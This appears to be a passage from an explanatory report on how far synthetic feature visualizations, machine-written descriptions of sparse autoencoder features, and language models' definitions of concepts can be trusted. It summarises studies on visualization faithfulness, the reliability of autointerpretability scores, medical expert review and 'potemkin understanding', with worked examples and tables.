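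Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1, since nobody has tampered with most networks. If a visualization of "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and higher only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers matter little, since those layers detect features such as edges and textures. But some of the later layers with low scores respond to parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should include.

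Their theoretical argument suggests that better optimisation won't solve the problem. A visualization shows where a unit's activity f(x) is highest, and the peak of a function reveals little about the rest of it. Suppose a viewer knows even more, namely the images that give the highest and lowest activity and the two values, which are 1 and 0. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no cleverer rule can guarantee a smaller error. If Φ(f) is everything the viewer knows and D is the rule that turns it into predictions, there is always another possible unit f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) for which

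max |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′max − f′min)/2,

where the maximum on the left is over all images x. The viewer can't even be sure whether a new image is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. This holds for neural networks trained in the usual way. A guarantee requires strong assumptions, such as that the activity changes very slowly as the image changes.

The proof shows that in the worst case some unit could mislead the viewer, not that most do, and participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues predicted activity better than chance. But the proof does mean that even a clear image can't establish by itself what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network and advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

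### More recognisable images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to improve the images by matching the activity that real images produce, rather than maximising a unit's activity. The method records how strongly the units at several layers respond to real images, such as photographs of a class, then optimises a new image until its activity has a similar distribution. An image covered in dog eyes would match badly, because no photograph of a dog produces so much eye activity. For inner units, the method also weights activity by its relevance to the unit, so that the grass behind an animal counts for little. Zhou and colleagues still class VITAL with activation maximisation, as a method whose optimised images may not be typical of what a unit responds to.

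Görgün and colleagues tested the images on 58 volunteers with three tasks of increasing difficulty. Participants rated how well an image matched a given word, rated how well it matched photographs that activated an inner unit, and described an image in their own words without any hint. VITAL's images did best on all three tasks. In the last task, a language model scored how close each description was to the class name, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 above those of the other methods. In a separate study, 42 people took a version of the older picking test. For inner units, they chose correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL and 88.9% with MACO, the 2023 method that fixes the strength of each wave.

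These results show that people recognise VITAL's images more easily, but a recognisable image can still misrepresent the network. The describing task counted the class name as the right answer. If a classifier identified melanomas by the ruler, a faithful image would show a ruler, and a participant who wrote "ruler" would score badly. VITAL also imitates the network's response to photographs of the class, so its images could look right partly because the photographs do.

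When VITAL visualizes a whole class, it doesn't weight activity by relevance by default, and its default picture of an agaric, a kind of mushroom, showed the whole mushroom. With weighting, the picture showed only the cap and the colour of the spores, which the researchers take to be what the classifier uses. They acknowledge a trade-off between images that people understand and images that are faithful to the model. A mycologist who approved the default picture might be approving a concept that the classifier doesn't have.

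### Choosing by elimination

The picking test is also flawed because participants can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what a unit responds to. They usually see the least activating images as well as the most activating ones. If the least activating photographs for a unit all show corn, and so does one of the two test photographs, a participant can choose the other one. Three participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues said that the least activating images played an important part in their decisions.

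In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much elimination helps. They reran the test on two of the networks from 2023, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the most activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs reveal almost nothing about the unit, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials).

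Elimination therefore helped more with one network than with the other, which makes their scores hard to compare. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 looked easier to interpret. But ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 was more than 26 points above its baseline, which reverses the ranking. The new ranking is also uncertain, because the margin of error from the two baselines alone is about 3 points, nearly as large as the new gap. The safer conclusion is that the test can't rank networks this close together.

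The flaw probably doesn't affect the finding that photographs help more than synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they couldn't answer by elimination.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the picking test with two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. They used features that sparse autoencoders had found in six networks. Two were supervised, meaning they had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on large collections of data for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing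 where it was active in them.

In the pointing task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The resulting score is called localizability. If p is the share of pixels with less activity than the clicked one, and m is the share with less than the photograph's average activity, the score is

s = 0.5 × p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

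A click scores 0.5 if it lands on a pixel of average activity and 1 if it lands on the most active pixel. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel more active than 85% of the others scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, although clicks spread evenly over the photograph would average 0.40 in this example.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers call what this task measures semanticity and score it in two ways. Plausibility is how well a description matches the parts of the photographs that most activate the feature, according to CLIP, which compares text with images. Agreement is how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature match. People can agree on a description and all be wrong, so neither score is enough alone.

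The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks. The table gives median scores, with localizability out of 100. The chance level for plausibility is about 0.19.

| Network | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
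| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B is the fairest comparison for the foundation models because it is about the same size, and it beat all four on localizability, plausibility and agreement. CLIP was one of the models compared and was also used to score plausibility, but the supervised networks also came out ahead with six other scoring networks. The localizability result is less certain because, when the researchers scored the same clicks using a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised networks, since the researchers picked the features that mattered most for sorting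 photographs into ImageNet's categories, and supervised networks are trained on this kind of task.

Networks that performed better on standard vision tasks were not reliably easier or harder to interpret. Interpretability scores tended to be higher for networks whose features' activity was more confined to a small part of the picture, a property called localizability (rank correlation 0.91). With only six networks, some other difference between them could explain this correlation.

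Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located those features least accurately and agreed on them least. A reviewer who feels sure of what a feature means may therefore be no more likely to be right. The study can't show how much the synthetic images contributed to these results, because participants always saw them together with photographs and heatmaps.

### What a reviewer can conclude

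A synthetic image shows that something in it can activate the unit very strongly, which is most useful when that something is a feature nobody had thought of. Suppose the synthetic image for "melanoma" has markings like those on a ruler, but no photograph in the hospital's collection contains a ruler. The reviewer now has a hypothesis that the collection could not have suggested, and can easily test it by adding rulers to ordinary photographs of moles and checking whether the classifier's melanoma score rises.

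The absence of a ruler from the image would be much weaker evidence. Participants in the study by Casper and colleagues often failed to identify triggers that were certainly there, even with ten images. To learn how the classifier treats ordinary melanomas, a reviewer needs to see some, along with the classifier's response to each.

Nearly all the participants in these studies were lay raters. The "experts" in Borowski and colleagues' study knew about neural networks, and they did no better than the others. In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 study, the experts were two of the authors. None of the studies recruited people for their knowledge of what the pictures showed, such as dermatologists for skin lesions. This hardly matters for pictures of dogs, which almost everyone can recognise, but it could matter for melanoma. A dermatologist might recognise a network of fine pigmented lines where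 a lay rater sees only texture, but might also mistake an artefact of the optimisation for a familiar sign of disease.

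## How far can machine-written descriptions of features be trusted?

A sparse autoencoder can find millions of features in a language model, far more than people could examine. Researchers therefore usually have another language model write a short description of each feature, such as "references to coffee", a practice called autointerpretability. A reviewer who relies on the description assumes that it fits the feature's activity, that the feature matches the human concept the description names, and that the model uses the feature accordingly. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true, and the usual scores test only the first.

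### From examples to a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic procedure in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for features. It has three steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
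2. Show a language model, the explainer, a sample of activating examples with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer saw 40 passages of 32 tokens each and wrote a description of what they had in common.
3. Give the description to a language model acting as scorer, which uses it to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The closer the predictions, the higher the score.

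The scores differ in what the scorer has to predict. In simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, it predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. If aᵢ is the actual activity on token i and pᵢ the predicted activity, with averages ā and p̄, the score is the correlation

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²],

which is 1 for perfect predictions up to scale and about 0 for guesses.

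Paulo and colleagues added scores that take less compute and use yes-or-no answers. For detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out those that activate the feature. For fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the right tokens. If a feature responds to the word "coffee" and the description is "texts about breakfast", the scorer may find many of the right passages without identifying which word matters, so detection will overstate the description's quality more than fuzzing does.

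Descriptions can also be tested on new text. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a description and write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. They took the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and a description passed if the average was higher for the first five. This test is lenient because any difference in the right direction counts.

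### Ten passages

Suppose a feature, like the one Ronge and colleagues found, responds to words beginning with "coff", and the explainer describes it as "references to coffee". The table gives made-up results for ten passages. To keep the arithmetic short, the scorer predicts one number per passage instead of one per token.

| Passage contains | Actual activity | Predicted activity | Detection answer |
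|---|---|---|---|
| "a cup of coffee" | 10 | 8 | Right |
| "fresh coffee beans" | 8 | 8 | Right |
| "the coffee shop" | 8 | 8 | Right |
| "coffee with milk" | 6 | 8 | Right |
| "carried the coffin" | 4 | 0 | Wrong |
| "a double espresso" | 0 | 8 | Wrong |
| "rain by evening" | 0 | 0 | Right |
| "her tax return" | 0 | 0 | Right |
| "the second violin" | 0 | 0 | Right |
| "a late goal" | 0 | 0 | Right |

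The scorer gets 8 of the 10 detection answers right, and the simulation score is 0.72. In a fuzzing test, the scorer would probably make the same two mistakes, rejecting a mark on "coffin" and accepting one on "espresso".

If a fifth passage about coffee, with an activity of 8, replaces the coffin passage, and one about gardening replaces the espresso passage, the detection score rises to 10 out of 10 and the simulation score to 0.98, although the feature and its description stay the same. This second set is closer to what researchers have often used. Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on ten passages, five with the strongest activity and five drawn at random, and a random passage is very unlikely to mention a coffin.

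Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculate how unlikely a scorer is to discover an error in a description by testing random passages. In their example, a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If a share n of all passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is 1 − (1 − n)⁵. When n is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 0.5%, so the scorer would almost never see a passage showing that half the description is wrong.

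Writing new sentences from the description would reveal this error, because about half of them would mention 2001 and leave the neuron inactive. But it would probably not reveal that a feature described as responding to coffee also responds to coffins, because someone asked for sentences about coffee is unlikely to write about a funeral. The test can find where a feature fails to respond, but it seldom finds what else the feature responds to. Finding that requires searching other text for activity the description doesn't cover.

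### Descriptions that fit badly

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neuron descriptions that had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the whole set. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that the description covered, and the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of the phrases their descriptions covered, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons fit the descriptions. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

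Among these 300, higher simulation scores did not correspond to better results (correlation −0.1), partly because all the scores fell in a narrow range. Neurons are also hard to describe, since most respond to several unrelated things. Paulo and colleagues found that features scored significantly higher than neurons.

The description also depends on which examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing examples on more than 500 features, scoring each description on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones spread evenly over the range of activity. When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, it wrote short, specific descriptions that ruled out inactive passages well but missed many of the weaker activations. When it was given examples from the whole range, its descriptions covered more activations but were sometimes too broad to mean much.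 A researcher who also scores descriptions on only the strongest examples will not notice that they miss weaker activations.

Scores tend to understate the harm done by a broad description, because active passages are far more common in the scoring sets than in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer using the description accepts 95% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. On a set with equal numbers of each, it is right 95% of the time. But according to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages. In a million passages, at most 100 would be active. The scorer would accept about 95 of those, along with about 50,000 inactive ones, so only about 1 in 500 of the passages it accepted would activate the feature.

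Some descriptions are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% of the descriptions Bills and colleagues produced contain the phrase "related to". As Huang and colleagues point out, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food, pizza ingredients, or both. An expert has to decide what such a description means before judging whether a feature matches it.

### Descriptions that are true of one dataset

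A description can fit every example in one collection of text and fail in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about what songs meant. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, and in a collection of novels, they described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Anyone who had seen only one of these collections would have had a clear and confident description that did not fit the other two.

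Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. However, they also found one in 82% of the top-activating sets for directions that the researchers had picked at random, which nobody would expect to stand for concepts. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences.

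Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of BERT's internal space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction usually have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. A shared theme among a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that theme, whether a machine or a person notices it.

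The collection can also lack the text that a feature responds to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 features that seemed "dead" because nothing in the usual dataset had activated them. They activated 576 of these features by writing prompts based on the words each feature made the model more or less likely to produce.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without collecting examples for each new feature. On a demanding test set sampled from the whole autoencoder, the best version's description matched the existing example-based one for 56% of features. But the model was trained on the existing descriptions, so it may have learned their mistakes, and a match doesn't show that a new description is correct.

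### The coffee features

Ronge and colleagues examined features of Llama 3.1 by hand and found several of these problems together. A feature described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to a photographer setting a camera's exposure. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model stopped using the word "exposure" in a sentence about photography. Another feature, supposedly for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison". A third, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

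Descriptions also failed to distinguish features from one another. One layer had five features whose descriptions mentioned coffee, including one for "cafés and coffee culture" and one for coffee's "cultural significance". The researchers chose ten terms to suit each description and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching description responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. Elsewhere in the model, three features had the same description, "references to coffee", but responded to different parts of the same text.

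These examples don't show how common such failures are, because Ronge and colleagues chose them to urge caution. In the same analysis, they also found features that behaved as described, including one for expressions of regret and sadness. The scores matter because a reviewer can't tell good descriptions from bad ones by reading them.

### Scores that change with the sample

Fuzzing, simulation and detection scores partly agree with human judgments. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions matched the text that activated the features. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

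But a feature's score can depend heavily on which passages the researcher happens to draw. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features at a time in two language models, changing one part of the procedure at each step. They measured reliability as

ICC = σ²between / (σ²between + σ²within),

where σ²between is the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and σ²within is the variation in a single feature's score when the procedure changes. A value below 0.5 counts as poor. When they drew a new random sample of activating examples from the same corpus, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero in both models, and that of detection scores was 0.18 and 0.07.

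The problem was not visible in average scores. Across four corpora, the mean detection score in one of the models stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, while individual features moved up and down the ranking. For simulation and detection, the ten or twenty best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the best on another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who sends only the top-scoring features to an expert is therefore choosing them partly by luck.

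Fuzzing scores were somewhat more consistent across draws, but they changed when a description was reworded without changing its meaning (reliability of 0.24 and 0.27). The score that agreed best with human ratings in one study was therefore sensitive to phrasing in the other. Both groups recommend using more than one score. It would also make sense for a review to score each feature on several draws and include some randomly chosen features.

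### What the feature does to the model's output

A description based on activating examples may leave out the feature's effect on the model's output, which can be quite different from what those examples suggest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that responded mainly to sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. Neither fact alone would suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but together they do.

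To test descriptions against output, they amplified a feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two unrelated features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They also tried writing descriptions from the output side. If v is the feature's direction, the model's own final layer turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary,

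w = W · LayerNorm(v),

where W is the matrix the model uses to choose its next token and LayerNorm rescales the direction first. The tokens with the highest scores are those the feature promotes. Descriptions based on these tokens usually did better than example-based ones at matching the model's output and worse at predicting what activated the feature. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both.

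The researchers read the input and output descriptions of 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for 13% they had no clear relation. So even when an input description had passed both tests, it was often incomplete on its own.

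Paulo and colleagues found a slight tendency for features with low fuzzing scores to be easier to explain by their effects on the model's output. One such feature made the model write words related to reputation, although the researchers had no simple explanation for the examples that activated it. A feature with a low score may therefore still have a recognisable meaning, found in its effects rather than in what activates it.

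It is harder to show that a model relies on a unit for the concept named in its description. Huang and colleagues used tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activity of chosen neurons with their activity when the year was 2000. If the neurons carried the year, the model should answer 2001. Choosing neurons by the scores of their descriptions changed the answers about as often as choosing them at random, except for neurons described as responding to numbers, which did somewhat better. Choosing the neurons whose activity best tracked the relevant words worked far better than either method.

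The last result rules out the explanation that no neurons in these layers affected the answer. Some groups of neurons did, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. The researchers had to change hundreds of neurons to have much effect, and they found no task in which changing a single one was enough. These results are for neurons in one old model, and features may do better, as the experiments that amplify them suggest.

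### Comparing features with human concepts

To test whether a feature matches a human concept, researchers need instances of the concept that people have identified without looking at the feature. Even an exact description of the feature, such as "words beginning with coff", would not show that the two match.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two collections of photographs that people had already annotated. One records details of birds, such as whether the belly is striped, and the other the objects in everyday scenes. For each concept, they looked for the feature, or combination of up to three features, that was active on the set of photographs closest to the set annotated with that concept. They measured the overlap by F1, which combines precision and recall.

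A feature can still match the annotations by responding to a spurious attribute, such as the reeds that most of the striped birds sit on. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one annotated attribute, for example by turning a plain belly into a striped one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background unchanged. They checked the edits with a classifier and by eye.

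The score for these pairs is T = Δadd − Δrem, where Δadd is the change in how often the features matched to the new attribute are active, and Δrem is the change for those matched to the old one. If features for "striped" are active in 20% of the original pictures and 60% of the edited ones, while those for "plain" fall from 70% to 40%, then T = 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7, out of a maximum of 2. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero, as expected.

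Across sizes from 128 to 4,096 features, larger autoencoders did not reliably do better. On the bird pictures, one common type, TopK, matched the annotations increasingly well up to 2,048 features, but its score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, there is more chance of finding one that happens to be active on the right photographs. For two other types, the two scores rose and fell together on the birds, and a third type's score on the edited pairs held roughly steady. On the everyday scenes, where the edits only removed objects, three of the four types got worse on the pairs at the largest sizes.

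Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size, but this advice may not apply to language models, whose autoencoders can have millions of features. The annotations also limit what the test can show, because a feature can't match a distinction that the annotators didn't record. A test on melanoma would need a dermatologist's annotations. Still, the edited pairs catch a kind of error that no score based on ordinary photographs can, and an expert could supply the attribute to change.

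### Medical features and medical experts

Medical studies have relied mostly on machines to check the descriptions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had Google's MedGemma describe features that responded to CT and MRI scans. They then gave a separate run of MedGemma the same images and five descriptions to choose from. It ranked the right one first for 83 of 100 features in one image model and 70 of 100 in another.

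These figures are weak evidence of how well the descriptions would fit new scans, because the judge saw the same images MedGemma had used to write them. The four wrong descriptions were also drawn at random from other features, so the judge might have picked the right one even if it was as vague as "scans of the abdomen". The features tested were the 100 that had scored best on an automatic measure of having a single meaning. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts a key next step.

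Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, took that step for text. They trained an autoencoder with 3,072 features on a system that finds medical passages to answer a question. MedGemma described each feature using five passages and five questions that strongly activated it and two passages that did not. Five medical experts then read the descriptions alongside new passages and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether the feature would be active. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages and had a correlation of 0.81 with the feature's activity. In all three errors, the experts expected an active feature to be inactive.

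The result shows that experts can use some of these descriptions to predict activity, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the best automatic scores. With 30 passages, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. The feature was inactive in half of the passages, and such passages will often be easy to reject because they are about an unrelated subject. The researchers also thank five clinicians working with Doctolib, their company, for reviewing the descriptions, so the experts may not have been independent of the company.

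When MedGemma made the predictions for a wider set of features, the average correlation was only 0.44 on the collection used for training and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. The doctors' higher correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that they predict better than MedGemma, because they saw only high-scoring features and their answers were averaged over five people.

The experts were also asked to predict the feature's activity, not to judge whether a passage was an instance of the concept. The two can differ, as another case from Bouchacourt and Brison shows. Someone asks which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A, and how often. The passage with the answer recommends checking blood fats and liver function every three months. A clinician would surely say the passage is about laboratory tests, but it contains neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring",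 and the feature described as "laboratory" was inactive on it.

The system ranked this passage 23rd. A passage about acne patients, which never mentioned children, came fourth because it activated the features for laboratory tests, retinoids and surveillance more strongly. Since the system ranks passages by comparing their features with those of the question, the researchers could see how much each feature contributed. They found that an overly narrow feature had helped to lower the correct passage's rank, which nobody could have learned from the feature's description, "laboratory", alone.

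## When does a wrong example show a different concept, and not a slip?

Suppose a model writes a haiku whose middle line has eight syllables instead of seven. The model may have the wrong rule for haikus, it may have the right rule but count badly, it may have slipped just this once, or it may have taken the request to mean any short poem about nature. An expert would reject the poem in every case, but only a wrong rule would mean that the model's concept of a haiku differs from the expert's.

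Linguists and psychologists distinguish between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, which can fail a test because of the prompt's format, output limits, or tokenization (the splitting of text into tokens). Tokens don't line up with syllables, which probably makes haikus harder for a model than its grasp of the syllable rule would suggest. An image generator that draws six fingers on a hand may also have a problem with execution.

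The test can also be at fault. *WorkGenesis* (2026) describes a review of failed items in professional tasks that checks for a defective criterion or an ambiguous task before attributing the failure to the model.

### Separating the causes

The simplest check is to ask the model for more examples. If a model gets one haiku in ten wrong at random, fewer than 1% of sets of five will contain three or more bad ones, so three bad haikus in five suggest a systematic cause. The model may misread the same prompt the same way each time, so the researcher should vary the wording and the subject. The expert can then look for what the rejected poems have in common. Middle lines that always have eight syllables instead of seven suggest that the model has the wrong rule, while a mix of six, eight and nine suggests that it counts poorly.

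The researcher can also show the model its own example in a new conversation and ask whether it fits the concept. The answer is most useful when compared with an expert's verdict.

| Expert's verdict | Model's answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not an instance | Instance | The model's concept differs from the expert's |
| Not an instance | Not an instance | Poor execution, a random slip or a misread prompt |
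| Instance | Not an instance | An unstable concept, or an error in classifying |
| Instance | Instance | No sign of a mismatch in this example |

The first row has another possible explanation. A model that can't count syllables may write a bad haiku and then accept it. The researcher can test this by supplying the counts. A model that still accepts the poem after being told that its lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables probably has the wrong rule. With images, the network that answers the question may not be the one that drew the picture, so the researcher may learn nothing from its answer about the concept behind the drawing.

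Asking for an edit that would make the example valid shows whether the model can find the fault, although the request reveals that there is one. Asking for the smallest edit that would make the example invalid can be more informative. A model that follows a 5-8-5 syllable rule for haiku might shorten the middle line to seven syllables, producing a real haiku.

### Keystones and potemkins

Exams can test people with a few questions because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if nobody with a mistaken idea of the concept would get them all right. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F_h the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone S is a minimal set of cases for which

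if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

The guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. A model might have an interpretation that no person would have, one that matches f* on all of S but differs elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages, and each case such a model gets wrong is a potemkin. For example, GPT-4o correctly defined a haiku, but when given the first line "___ man", which needed four more syllables, it filled the gap with "Old", which has only one.

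The study used definitions as keystones. Seven models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also classify examples, generate an example under set constraints, and edit an example to make it an instance or a non-instance.

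The source of the verdicts varied by subject. For literary techniques, Mancoridis and colleagues judged the generated and edited examples themselves. For game theory, economics PhD students wrote the examples to be classified, and a program checked the games that the models generated or edited. For biases, the researchers hired psychologists through Upwork, a freelancing site. Three psychologists judged each Reddit post used for classification, and the majority verdict counted. Six psychologists, possibly including some of the same people, judged the generated examples, but the reported numbers imply only about one verdict per example.

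The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the figures need some interpretation even for the older models.

### What the failure rates measure

The models misclassified about 27% of examples, and the researchers doubled that rate to get 0.55, so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. Doubling makes sense if the errors come from guesses. A model that knew the answer in a share k of cases and guessed at random between two answers in the rest would be wrong in (1 − k)/2 of all cases, and doubling that gives 1 − k, the share it didn't know. But a model with a different concept is wrong wherever that concept differs from the correct one, not at random, so the undoubled error rate measures the difference directly.

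The table gives plain error rates by domain, averaged over the seven models.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were worst at generating examples in game theory, the domain where they classified best. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to generate a correct game for any of the nine concepts but misclassified only 18% of the examples. If the models simply had the wrong concepts, they should have classified badly in the same domains where they generated badly.

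Many of the wrong examples may be due to how strict the generation tasks were. One task required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player could do better without another doing worse), sometimes with no number repeated. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail to fill in such a table. The literary tasks also had conditions such as a theme, a grammatical form and a required word, and the published rates don't separate answers that got the concept wrong from those that failed a condition.

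For biases, the models did well when they could invent a clear case and worse when they had to judge a real person's post. Their concepts may differ from human ones near the boundary, but the posts may also have been hard for the psychologists to judge.

The overall rate for editing depends heavily on game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 verdicts. The program made game theory edits easy to check, so the researchers collected ten per model and concept. Counting each concept equally would lower the rate from 0.40 to about 0.35. For generation, they collected only one example per model and concept, so the study can't show whether a model that failed once would have failed again in the same way.

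These objections weaken the claim that the models had different concepts, but not the narrower finding that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could apply the concept. *CORE* (2025) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where models that had failed an exercise could usually recite the definition of the concept behind it.

### Do people apply what they can define?

The argument about keystones assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, give reasons to doubt this. They cite earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd one.

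In one study, 142 people chose between two endings for short descriptions of everyday events. In one description, the soup is on the table when someone turns on the stove. The correct ending is that the soup gets colder, but people often answered "warmer", as did many of the 46 language models tested. Average human accuracy was 71%. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they retook the questions they had got wrong, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

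Studdiford and Lupyan didn't test the 32 concepts, and people might do very well on those. But Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group either. They offered examples chosen to show that people wouldn't make such mistakes.

A harder keystone, which required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, improved the models' later performance only modestly. But the measure of later performance was demanding, because a model had to answer ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 95% of the time would do that only about 60% of the time.

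### Giving the model what it seems to lack

Another way to find the cause of a failure is to give the model the relevant information and see whether it still fails. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether three small open models could recognise a character's mental state and predict what the character would do. Llama 3.1 recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. When it was reminded of the mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%. Much of its failure therefore came from not using information it already had.

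In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that included recent models. They made harder versions of Korean exam questions without changing the knowledge required. The middle version required determining whether a rule applied to a case, and the hardest required determining which of two or more competing rules governed. Professional annotators checked the 287 questions that the researchers kept.

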